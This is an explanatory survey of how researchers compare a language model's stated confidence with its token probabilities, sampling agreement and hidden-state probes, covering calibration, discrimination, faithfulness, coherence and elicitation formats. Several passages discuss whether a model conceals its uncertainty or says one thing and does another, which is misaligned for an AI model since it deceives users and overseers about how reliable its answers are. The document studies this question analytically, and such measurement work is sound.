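# Measuring whether a language model's stated confidence, token probabilities and hidden states agree

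## The three signals and why they are compared

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. It nearly always answers when asked a question, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. Anyone who relies on such a model therefore wants to know how likely a particular answer is to be right. They can estimate this from three signals: the confidence the model states when asked how sure it is, the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, and the activations inside the network while it produced the answer. A signal here means any one way of reading the model's uncertainty about an answer.

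Nothing forces the signals to agree. They come from the same network, often from the same run, but they are different quantities.

### One question through the model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes the sample question "Who was the third president of the United States?" The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (about sixty in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google). Each layer updates a token's vector using that vector and those of earlier tokens. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer.

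At the last token of the prompt, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens have logits high enough to matter: "Thomas" with 5, "John" with 3 and "James" with 2. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model writes "Thomas" and runs again with that token added to the text, and "Jefferson" gets a probability of 0.98. A token score combines the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote into one number for the whole answer. Multiplying them gives 0.82. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses their geometric mean instead, which is 0.91 here, so that long answers do not score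 low just because they are long.

If the prompt also asked for a confidence, the model goes on to write "Probability: 0.9". These digits are also tokens, and they come from a next-token distribution computed from a hidden state a few positions later. The stated 0.9 is about the claim that Jefferson was the third president, whereas the token score is the probability of one particular string. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) emphasizes this difference. "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Jefferson" split the probability of the same answer, so each can score low even when the model assigns almost no probability to any other president.

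The hidden state is the hardest of the three to read. The next-token distribution is a fixed function of the final hidden state, so that state carries at least as much information as the distribution does, and possibly more. To get at it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts something (such as whether the answer is right) from the hidden state $h$. A linear probe for a yes-or-no target computes

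$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fitted weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher has to pick a layer and a token. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, read the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, read the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the stated confidence. Either way, the number that comes out is the probe's. It depends on the examples and the target that someone chose for training, which is not true of a token probability.

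Many studies add two further signals. The first is P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues. They show the model the question with its own proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of "(A)". This is still a token probability, but the token is a verdict on the answer, so the probability is no longer split among different ways of wording "Jefferson". The second is P(I know), the probability of answering correctly, which the same group trained models to estimate from the question alone.

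The second is sampling agreement. The researcher asks the same question $M$ times with some randomness switched on and counts how many of the sampled answers $\hat{y}_i$ match the answer under test, $\tilde{y}$:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}]$$

If ten samples give Jefferson seven times, Adams twice and Monroe once, the agreement for Jefferson is 0.7. Semantic entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$ when samples are grouped by meaning. It is 0.80 in this example and would be 0 if all ten samples meant the same thing.

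### Calibration and discrimination

A study needs a correctness label to judge whether any of these numbers is good. The label records whether the model's own answer was right under a stated grading rule, so it depends on the rule chosen. Kim and Kang first accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match instead, measured accuracy on the same answers fell by about 11 percentage points on average.

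Calibration is the match between a confidence value and the share of answers at that value that are right. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and averages the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the size of the bin:

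$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.5 to five others, three of them right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first bin and 0.6 in the second. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in each bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. Papers define the bins differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into ten bins, while Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1.

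ECE does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. In the example, the model is too confident in one bin and not confident enough in the other, and its mean confidence equals its accuracy (both are 0.7). Michael and colleagues therefore also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Across eleven models released in 2024 and 2025, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test but underconfident on easy science questions.

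Discrimination is a separate property: how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

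An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Of the ten answers above, seven are right and three are wrong, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 3. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62. Changing the confidence values while keeping the same ten answers shows how independent the two measures are.

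| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.5 on five | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Both values halved: 0.45 and 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 |

A model that always states its own average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 came close to this when Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, had it solve grade-school arithmetic problems step by step. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.064 and no discrimination between right and wrong answers.

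Not every paper's formula includes the half point for ties, so it is worth checking. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) prints the formula with strict wins only, which, taken literally, gives the constant signal 0 instead of 0.5. Stated confidence produces many ties because models favour round values. Xiong and colleagues found mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

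### Why anyone compares them

Most people who use a language model see only its text, so they miss any uncertainty that appears only in the other signals. Steyvers and colleagues measured this loss. They showed participants a question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The model's own confidence, read from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions and from P(True) on short-answer ones, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The AUROC for the participants' judgements was 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

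In a second experiment, the explanations contained phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the judgements where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, the loss shrank. They selected these judgements from existing data rather than running a new trial, but the result suggests that people can use the information when the wording conveys it. How much of this information a model would express unprompted remains open, and the way to find out is to compare stated confidence directly with the other signals.

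Researchers also compare the signals because many commercial models expose neither token probabilities nor hidden states. Stated confidence has to stand in for them, and researchers need to check on open models whether it can. According to Ghosh and colleagues, studies often treat stated confidence, probes and sampling agreement as interchangeable without checking that they are.

A third reason to compare the signals is honesty, which calibration does not establish. Lin and colleagues define a model as honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally. They point out that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, without using its own internal uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines a response as faithful if the decisiveness of each assertion matches the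 model's intrinsic confidence in it. "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is faithful when the model's confidence in 1961 is low, whether or not the date is right. Unlike calibration, which compares a signal with the facts, faithfulness compares two signals with each other. When those signals disagree, some readers conclude that the model knows more than it says, or even that it deceives, which is a much stronger claim than that two numbers differ.

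### First results and a conflict

Current research on stated confidence began in 2022, when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. They paired each problem with GPT-3's own answer and a target confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of problem. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic and compared its stated confidence with two other measures, a score based on the answer's token probabilities and the probability of "True" after training on correctness labels.

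From the start, which signal was best calibrated depended on the task. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, stated confidence had a calibration error of 16.4%, compared with 33.7% for the token score and 38.4% for the probability of "True". On multiplication and division, stated confidence had an error of 19.0%, compared with 9.4% for the token score, 7.1% for the probability of "True" and 8.5% for a constant guess. A linear probe on GPT-3 embeddings of the questions and answers also generalized to multiplication and division. Lin and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that the model had features related to its own accuracy before it was trained to express them. The evidence is indirect because the embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for another purpose.

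Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 0.5. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. To estimate P(I know), they added an output to the network and trained it on trivia questions, with 30 sampled answers to each. It reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on completing passages from stories, and it was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

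They also looked briefly at a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's preferences that turns a raw model into an assistant. Its token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, though flattening them by a single constant largely corrected this. By 2023 nearly every widely used model had gone through RLHF, which raised the question of whether asking a model for its confidence would work better than reading its token probabilities.

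Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that ChatGPT's stated confidence could be better calibrated than what they call the model's conditional probability. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for conditional probability. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, asking for one guess barely helped (0.234 against 0.256), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the ECE to 0.065. Results for the open model Llama 2 were less consistent. Xiong and colleagues, working at about the same time, came to the opposite view of stated confidence. GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.63 over eight datasets. With GPT-3.5, using agreement among five samples raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 0.56 to 0.73, and on the grade-school arithmetic problems from 0.55 to 0.93.

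The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities for most of their models, so they estimated the conditional probability from ten samples. That estimate is a form of sampling agreement, which did worse than stated confidence in their paper but better in Xiong and colleagues' paper. (Xiong and colleagues did test real token probabilities, on GPT-3, and found them only somewhat better than stated confidence.) Tian and colleagues tested factual recall, while Xiong and colleagues tested mostly reasoning. The papers also differ in whether they emphasize calibration or discrimination, which probably explains much of the conflict. When Xiong and colleagues ran the several-guesses prompt on GPT-3.5, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than sampling agreement, with an average ECE of 0.178 against 0.187, but clearly worse at discrimination,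 with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.73.

Kim and Kang have since shown that, with real token probabilities, the result of the comparison can also reverse depending on the text placed before the answer. The rows from Xiong and colleagues also don't compare the two signals on the same answers. GPT-3.5 solved 80% of the arithmetic problems when it reasoned step by step, as it did for the agreement score, but 23% under the several-guesses prompt.

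## Deciding what must match and what counts as agreement

Two numbers can disagree only if they are about the same thing. A stated confidence of 0.9 and a token score of 0.4 don't conflict if they concern different answers, or if one is the chance that an answer is right and the other is the chance that the model words it in a certain way. Even when two signals measure the same thing, "agree" has several meanings, and the signals can agree in one sense but not in another.

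### The same question and the same answer

The alignment rule, as Kim and Kang formulate it, requires the stated confidence, the token score and the correctness label to refer to the same question and to the answer the model itself gave. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia and states a confidence of 0.8. A low token score for "Canberra" would not be evidence of disagreement, because the 0.8 was about Sydney. This mistake is easy to make because datasets supply a reference answer that can be scored directly. Kim and Kang measured its effect by deliberately scoring the reference answer instead of the model's. When they read token scores after the prompt that had produced the model's answer, the switch lowered the score by 0.458 on average and changed the ECE difference between the two signals by 0.224. When they read the scores after the question alone,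 the changes were only 0.048 and 0.054.

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, depart from the rule in another way. They compared five kinds of confidence estimate on eight open models. For question answering, their token-level estimate was the average log-probability of the tokens in the question, which they describe as a measure of how surprising the question is to the model. This estimate has the same value whatever the model answers, though it may well predict errors, since models know less about obscure people and places.

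The set of questions has to match too. In the test data of Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence was available for 1,166 questions and sampling agreement for 2,451, but only 842 questions had both and a probe score. When each signal was scored on all the questions it was available for, the calibration errors were almost equal, at 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for sampling agreement. On the 842 shared questions, they were 0.037 and 0.070.

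A subtler mismatch arises when the measures share a question and an answer but refer to different events. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model answers the question about Australia 100 times. It writes "Canberra" 45 times, "It's Canberra" 20 times and "Sydney" 35 times. A researcher reads three numbers from one of the runs in which it wrote "Canberra".

| Quantity | The event it is about | Value |
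|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wording | The model writes exactly "Canberra" | 0.45 |
| P(I know) | The model answers the question correctly | 0.65 |
| P(True) | "Canberra" is the correct answer | 0.90 |

All three can be right. The model writes that string 45% of the time, and it answers correctly 65% of the time. The 0.90 is well calibrated if nine in ten of the answers that receive a P(True) of 0.90 are correct. If the model had answered "Sydney" instead, P(I know) would still be 0.65, because the model estimates it from the question alone, but P(True) might be 0.1.

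The difference between P(I know) and P(True) also depends on how the model's answers are generated. If the model always gives its most probable answer, as in Mahaut and colleagues' experiments, both concern whether that one answer is right, and they differ only in whether the model is shown the answer first. With random sampling, P(I know) is instead the average chance of being right over all the answers the model might give.

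Semantic entropy, like P(I know), describes the question rather than any one answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for this on open-ended questions by sampling five responses and comparing their semantic entropy with their average stated confidence.

### Before the answer, after it, or after reasoning

A model's uncertainty can change between the end of the question and the end of its reply, so the point at which the researcher reads each signal also matters. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four answer options each. They trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to predict both the confidence the model later stated and a calibrated token score for the option it chose. Probes on the last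 token of the question, before the options, predicted almost nothing about either signal. Probes on the last token before the answer, after the options, predicted both fairly well.

Their experiments with GPT-4o show that token scores can also reflect a decision. The researchers told the model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a given threshold. Abstention depended on both the threshold and the model's token scores from an earlier run in which it could not abstain. But token scores taken under the threshold instruction already reflected the threshold, so once the researchers knew such a score, the threshold added little to their prediction of whether the model would abstain. A study that takes stated confidence from a prompt that doesn't allow abstention, and token scores from one with the threshold instruction, is comparing a confidence with something closer to a decision.

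Reasoning adds another source of variation because a model's written reasoning differs from run to run. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case. Stated confidence from one run can therefore differ from a token score from another simply because the reasoning in the two runs led to different conclusions. A researcher can avoid this by reading every signal after the same reasoning text, or by averaging each signal over many runs and comparing the averages.

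### Five senses of agreement

With the object fixed, the researcher still has to say what kind of agreement the intended use requires.

| Sense | What it requires | A use that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Same ordering (association) | The signals rise and fall together across questions | Sending the least certain answers to a human reviewer |
| Same magnitude | The values are close on a common scale | Showing users a percentage that stands for an internal one |
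| Same decision | The signals lead to the same choice at given thresholds | Letting a model answer or abstain |
| Same response to a change | The signals move together when the evidence, the prompt or the activations change | Using one signal to monitor another in new conditions |
| Same internal source | The model computes the signals from the same internal information | Claiming that a model reports, or conceals, its own uncertainty |

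Zhang and colleagues measure ordering and magnitude separately because two signals can agree on one but not the other. If stated confidence on three questions is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 and the token scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, both signals rank the questions in the same order. A reviewer with time to check only one answer would choose the same one using either signal, but a user who saw the stated numbers would trust the answers far too much if the token scores were accurate. If stated confidence is instead 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 and the token scores are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, the signals differ by at most 0.02 on each question but rank the questions in opposite orders.

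Faithful expression of uncertainty, as defined in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, is a form of magnitude agreement. For a response that makes $n$ assertions $A$, the measure is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A)-\mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

Decisiveness, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion based only on the response, as estimated by a second language model. Intrinsic confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(A)$, is the share of 20 fresh samples that do not contradict the assertion. If 8 of the 20 contradict it, confidence is 0.6. Faithfulness is then 0.6 if the response states the assertion flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, and 0.9 if it uses a hedge that readers take to mean 70%.

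Averaging this over a dataset would give a high score to a model that never hedges if it was usually confident. The paper therefore gives every level of confidence equal weight, so that a model that never hedges scores 0.5. The Gemini and GPT models it tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. The best result with any prompt was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra. These models are from 2024, and their scores matter less now than a quirk of the scale. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average distance from 0.5 is 0.25. A model that hedged every answer to exactly 50% would therefore score about 0.75, higher than any model in the paper, even though its hedges wouldn't show which answers it was unsure of.

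A measure of ordering would detect such a model. *MetaFaith* (2025), a later study that follows the same approach, uses rank correlation to compare confidence with decisiveness. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, still match magnitudes, and train models to add suitable hedges without changing which answers they tend to give.

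Decision agreement can fail even when a model states high confidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and separately let them choose between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$ points on average, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

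This may mean that the models failed to apply the scoring rule, not that they held a lower confidence than they stated. Smolin and Wilder tested for this by presenting the same choice in three ways: act if the probability is above 33%, decide whether to act when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet at 2 to 1. The three are equivalent for anyone who maximizes the expected result. Weaker models treated them differently, and often required a higher probability before betting. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail.

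Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test for agreement without assuming a scoring rule. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then predict the true diagnosis twice, once from the stated probability alone and once from the probability and the decision together. If the decision improves the prediction, the model used information about the patient that its stated probability left out. They also check that the decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises, because a model that reported and acted at random would pass the prediction test. On diagnosis tasks in four medical settings, the stated probabilities left information out, but not much in the strongest models.

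The last two senses of agreement cannot be established from paired numbers alone. Stated confidence and a token score may rise and fall together only because hard questions lower both. If a user then adds a misleading document to the prompt, the stated confidence could rise while the token score does not, which their earlier association would not have predicted. Testing whether signals respond together requires an intervention, such as steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model generates text.

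Showing that the measures share an internal source is harder still, because two separate computations could respond to difficulty in the same way. Many claims about honesty nevertheless rely on this sense of agreement. Someone who says that a model hides its doubts is claiming that information about its uncertainty was available when the model stated its confidence.

### Agreement is neither calibration nor coherence

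Two well-calibrated signals can still disagree about individual answers. Suppose each signal takes only the values 0.75 and 0.25, and the four combinations are equally common. The signals then differ on half the answers, though both can be well calibrated.

| Signal A | Signal B | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.5 |
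| 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 0 |

When signal A is 0.75, accuracy is 1 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half, which averages to 0.75. When A is 0.25, accuracy averages 0.25. The same holds for B, so both signals are perfectly calibrated. But their correlation is zero, because A's value does not help predict B's, and with a cutoff at 0.5 they lead to the same decision on only half of the questions. Neither signal is faulty, since each has an AUROC of 0.75. Their average has an AUROC of 0.875 because each contains information that the other lacks. Replacing one signal with the other, or training them to match, could lose information here.

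Two signals can also agree when both are badly calibrated, so agreement alone doesn't show that either can be trusted. If both equal 0.9 on every question and the model gets half the questions right, they agree exactly and are both too high by 0.4. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found something close to this in a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. On hard factual questions, its stated confidence and its P(True) were both mostly near 1, whether or not the answer was right. Calibration error, measured with a root-mean-square version of ECE, was 0.778 for stated confidence, 0.700 for P(True) and 0.251 for sampling agreement.

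Matta and colleagues mainly study a third property, probabilistic coherence, which concerns a single signal across related questions. To count as a probability, the signal must obey the rules of probability, including the rule that the confidences in all the mutually exclusive answers to a question sum to 1. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 questions, grouped them by meaning and added up the confidence in each distinct answer. The sums differed from 1 by an average of 5.06 for stated confidence and 4.13 for P(True). Errors that large are possible only if the model gives high confidence to many incompatible answers in turn. Sampling agreement passes this test automatically because the samples' shares always sum to 1.

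Another of their tests uses two-step questions, such as "Which city does the director of *Parasite* come from?" The easier version supplies the first step: "Which city does Bong Joon-ho come from?" Confidence in the full question should not exceed confidence in the easier one. When confidence was measured by sampling agreement, it was higher for the full question in 31% of cases. On smaller samples from five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%. Stated confidence was higher for the full question in only 4.9% of cases, but this is a ceiling effect, because a model that states nearly 1 for everything has no room to rate the full question higher.

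The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. With 16 samples per question, chance alone will give the harder question higher confidence in some pairs. The extra information in the easier question can also lower confidence for a good reason. For example, a model may be sure that the wrong person directed the film and correctly recall where that person comes from, so it will be confident in its answer to the full question. When the easier version names the real director, whose home town the model can't recall, its confidence should fall, and this breaks no rule of probability. Matta and colleagues also point out that, because they use the share of samples as the model's confidence, a violation may mean either that the confidence is incoherent or that sampling does not measure it.

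### Is there one confidence to measure?

This still leaves open what the signals are meant to measure. One view is that a model has a single degree of confidence in each answer, which every signal measures with more or less noise. Another is that the model holds several kinds of information about its reliability, and different signals draw on different mixtures of it. A sceptic can hold that there is nothing stable to measure.

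Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence for a single quantity. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs from a model, namely one numerical probability, two graded judgements and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. They then assumed that one hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the probability of a yes is given by

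$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. The fitted constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ allow each decision its own threshold and its own amount of noise, but a higher $z$ must always make a yes more likely.

The test was to hide some of the outputs, infer $z$ from the others and predict the hidden ones. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of hidden outputs in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Using two numbers for $z$ instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone preserved over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

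However, these results cover only what models write, not their token scores or hidden states. Also, $z$ is a belief about an outside event, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, not about whether the model's own answer is right.

Kumaran and Daw's group compared stated confidence with token scores, and they argue for a representation with more than one dimension. The two signals correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each signal helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the other. Stated confidence did so even though it separated right from wrong answers less well than the token score.

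That result is still compatible with the single-quantity view, because two noisy readings of one number would also each add information to the other. The probes on Gemma 3 27B allow a sharper test. Just before the answer, the hidden state explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the token score. If a single number in the hidden state were responsible for both, the signals should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.39\times0.58}=0.48$. The correlation implied by Kumaran and colleagues' figures is closer to 0.35. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the information behind the two signals overlaps heavily without being identical. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* gives further evidence from the same model family. Kumaran and colleagues found there that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the mean and the lowest value, together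 explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence.

The sceptic can point to Ghosh and colleagues, who asked models to state their confidence as a number, as a verbal label, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. The rank correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, so the formats barely agreed. However, about 87% of the numerical answers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate. The models also had at most 7 billion parameters, and weak models were incoherent in Smolin and Wilder's tests too. Part of the dispute may therefore come from people studying different models.

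Researchers also disagree about what "confidence" means. For Smolin and Wilder, a model has a belief to the extent that attributing one to it predicts its behaviour. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers usually mean something stronger, a real internal state that helps cause the behaviour. They think it plausible that language models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual signals would track them. A stated confidence is one random draw from several the model could have produced. Agreement between samples depends on settings the user chooses, and almost any model will look consistent at a low enough temperature. Token probabilities apply to strings rather than to the claims that confidence is about.

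The competing views make different predictions. If the model has a single underlying confidence, averaging each signal over many runs and prompts should bring the signals closer together, and any remaining differences should look random. A change that shifts the confidence should also shift every signal. If there are several kinds of information, some disagreement should remain after averaging and predict something, such as which questions the model declines to answer. Researchers should also be able to change one signal without changing another. If nothing stable underlies the signals, they should keep changing with the wording of the prompt, however many runs researchers average.

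## Eliciting stated confidence

A model states its confidence in response to a request, so the wording of the request is part of the measurement. The researcher chooses the form of the reply, whether to ask for the answer and the confidence in one prompt or two, whether the model reasons first, and how to convert its output into a number. Each choice can change the measured confidence even when the question and the answer stay the same.

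### Numbers

In most studies, researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested the 0–100 scale on six models with knowledge questions, grade-school arithmetic and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were correct.

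They then varied the scale and measured discrimination with a quantity called meta-d′. Let $H$ be the share of right answers with a confidence above some cutoff, and $F$ the share of wrong answers above it. Then

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the matching position on a standard normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers lie above the cutoff, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If the two shares are equal, it is 0.

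A scale from 0 to 20 gave the highest meta-d′ in every model, and a scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest. For GPT-5.2, moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised meta-d′ from 1.84 to 1.92 and lowered the calibration error (ECE) from 0.08 to 0.05. Part of the gain in meta-d′ may come from the 0.9 cutoff, since two values (19 and 20) are above it on the 0–20 scale but only one (10) is on a 0–10 scale. ECE does not depend on that cutoff, and it also fell in all six models. A likely reason is that the 0–20 scale contains fewer of the round numbers that models tend to give. In the two open models that Dai and Wang examined more closely, multiples of five received over 90% of the probability at the confidence token on the 0–100 scale and just under 70% on the 0–20 scale.

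Unusual ranges made the results worse. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' replies stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. When it ran from 3 to 38, more than half of the replies were still multiples of five, and 21% of one model's replies fell well outside the range.

Small changes in wording seem to matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two nearly equivalent requests for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, and the replies correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the prompt more, asking for a "probability" or a "confidence" on scales of 0–1, 0–100% and 0–10, and found that larger models gave more stable values across prompts.

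### Labels and hedging words

Verbal labels avoid the tendency to choose round numbers, but researchers have to convert them into numbers to compare magnitudes. Ghosh and colleagues used five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and at first set each label's value to the accuracy of the answers that carried it. That is circular, because it makes the labels look calibrated whatever the model does, so they switched to a fixed value for each label. Another solution is to put the numbers in the prompt, as Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) did in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, with ten labels from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

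Hedging words in free text, such as "I think" or "probably", are the closest to what users read but the hardest to score, since a model might use "perhaps" consistently but not in the way people do. To allow for this, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, defined each hedge by how the model itself uses it. They measured a sentence's confidence as the faithfulness score does, by the share of fresh samples that do not contradict it. A hedge's value is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. They computed these values for 13 models on 11 datasets, using a prompt that told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

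Within a dataset, the values carried over fairly well to new questions. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting a sentence's confidence from its hedge was 0.11, but it rose to 0.26 when the values came from a different dataset. Different hedges also had similar values. In 12 of the 13 models, a single hedge's value varied more across datasets than the values of different hedges varied within a dataset, relative to their averages. A reader who sees "probably" in such a model's output therefore learns little about its sampling agreement without knowing what kind of question it was answering.

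The order of the hedges looked more stable, with rank correlations between datasets of about 0.7 or higher in most models. Much of this stability came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan counted as a separate category. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So for many models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

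### Answer-or-pass bets

A bet asks for a decision instead of a description. The bet that Ghosh and colleagues offered, with a penalty of 2 points for a wrong answer, made answering worthwhile only above a confidence of 2/3. For any penalty $\lambda$, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a pass, the same reasoning shows that a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

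$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

One bet therefore shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below a threshold, but several bets with different penalties can narrow the range. The threshold is 0.8 for a penalty of 4 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9, so a model that answers at 4 and passes at 9 should have a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9.

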